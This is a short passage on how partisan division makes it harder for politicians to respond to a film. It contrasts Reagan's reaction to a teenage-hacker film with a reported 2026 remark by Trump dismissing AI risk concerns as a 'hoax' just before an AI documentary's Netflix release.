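Partisan division makes it harder for a leader to act on a film. Reagan could ask a naive question about a teenage hacker without seeming to side with the other party. Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026) reports that on 14 September 2026, the day before *The AI Doc* reached Netflix, Trump called the recent concerns about AI a "hoax" and efforts to limit it a "SICK conspiracy". A Republican official moved by the film the next evening would have had to contradict the president to say so.
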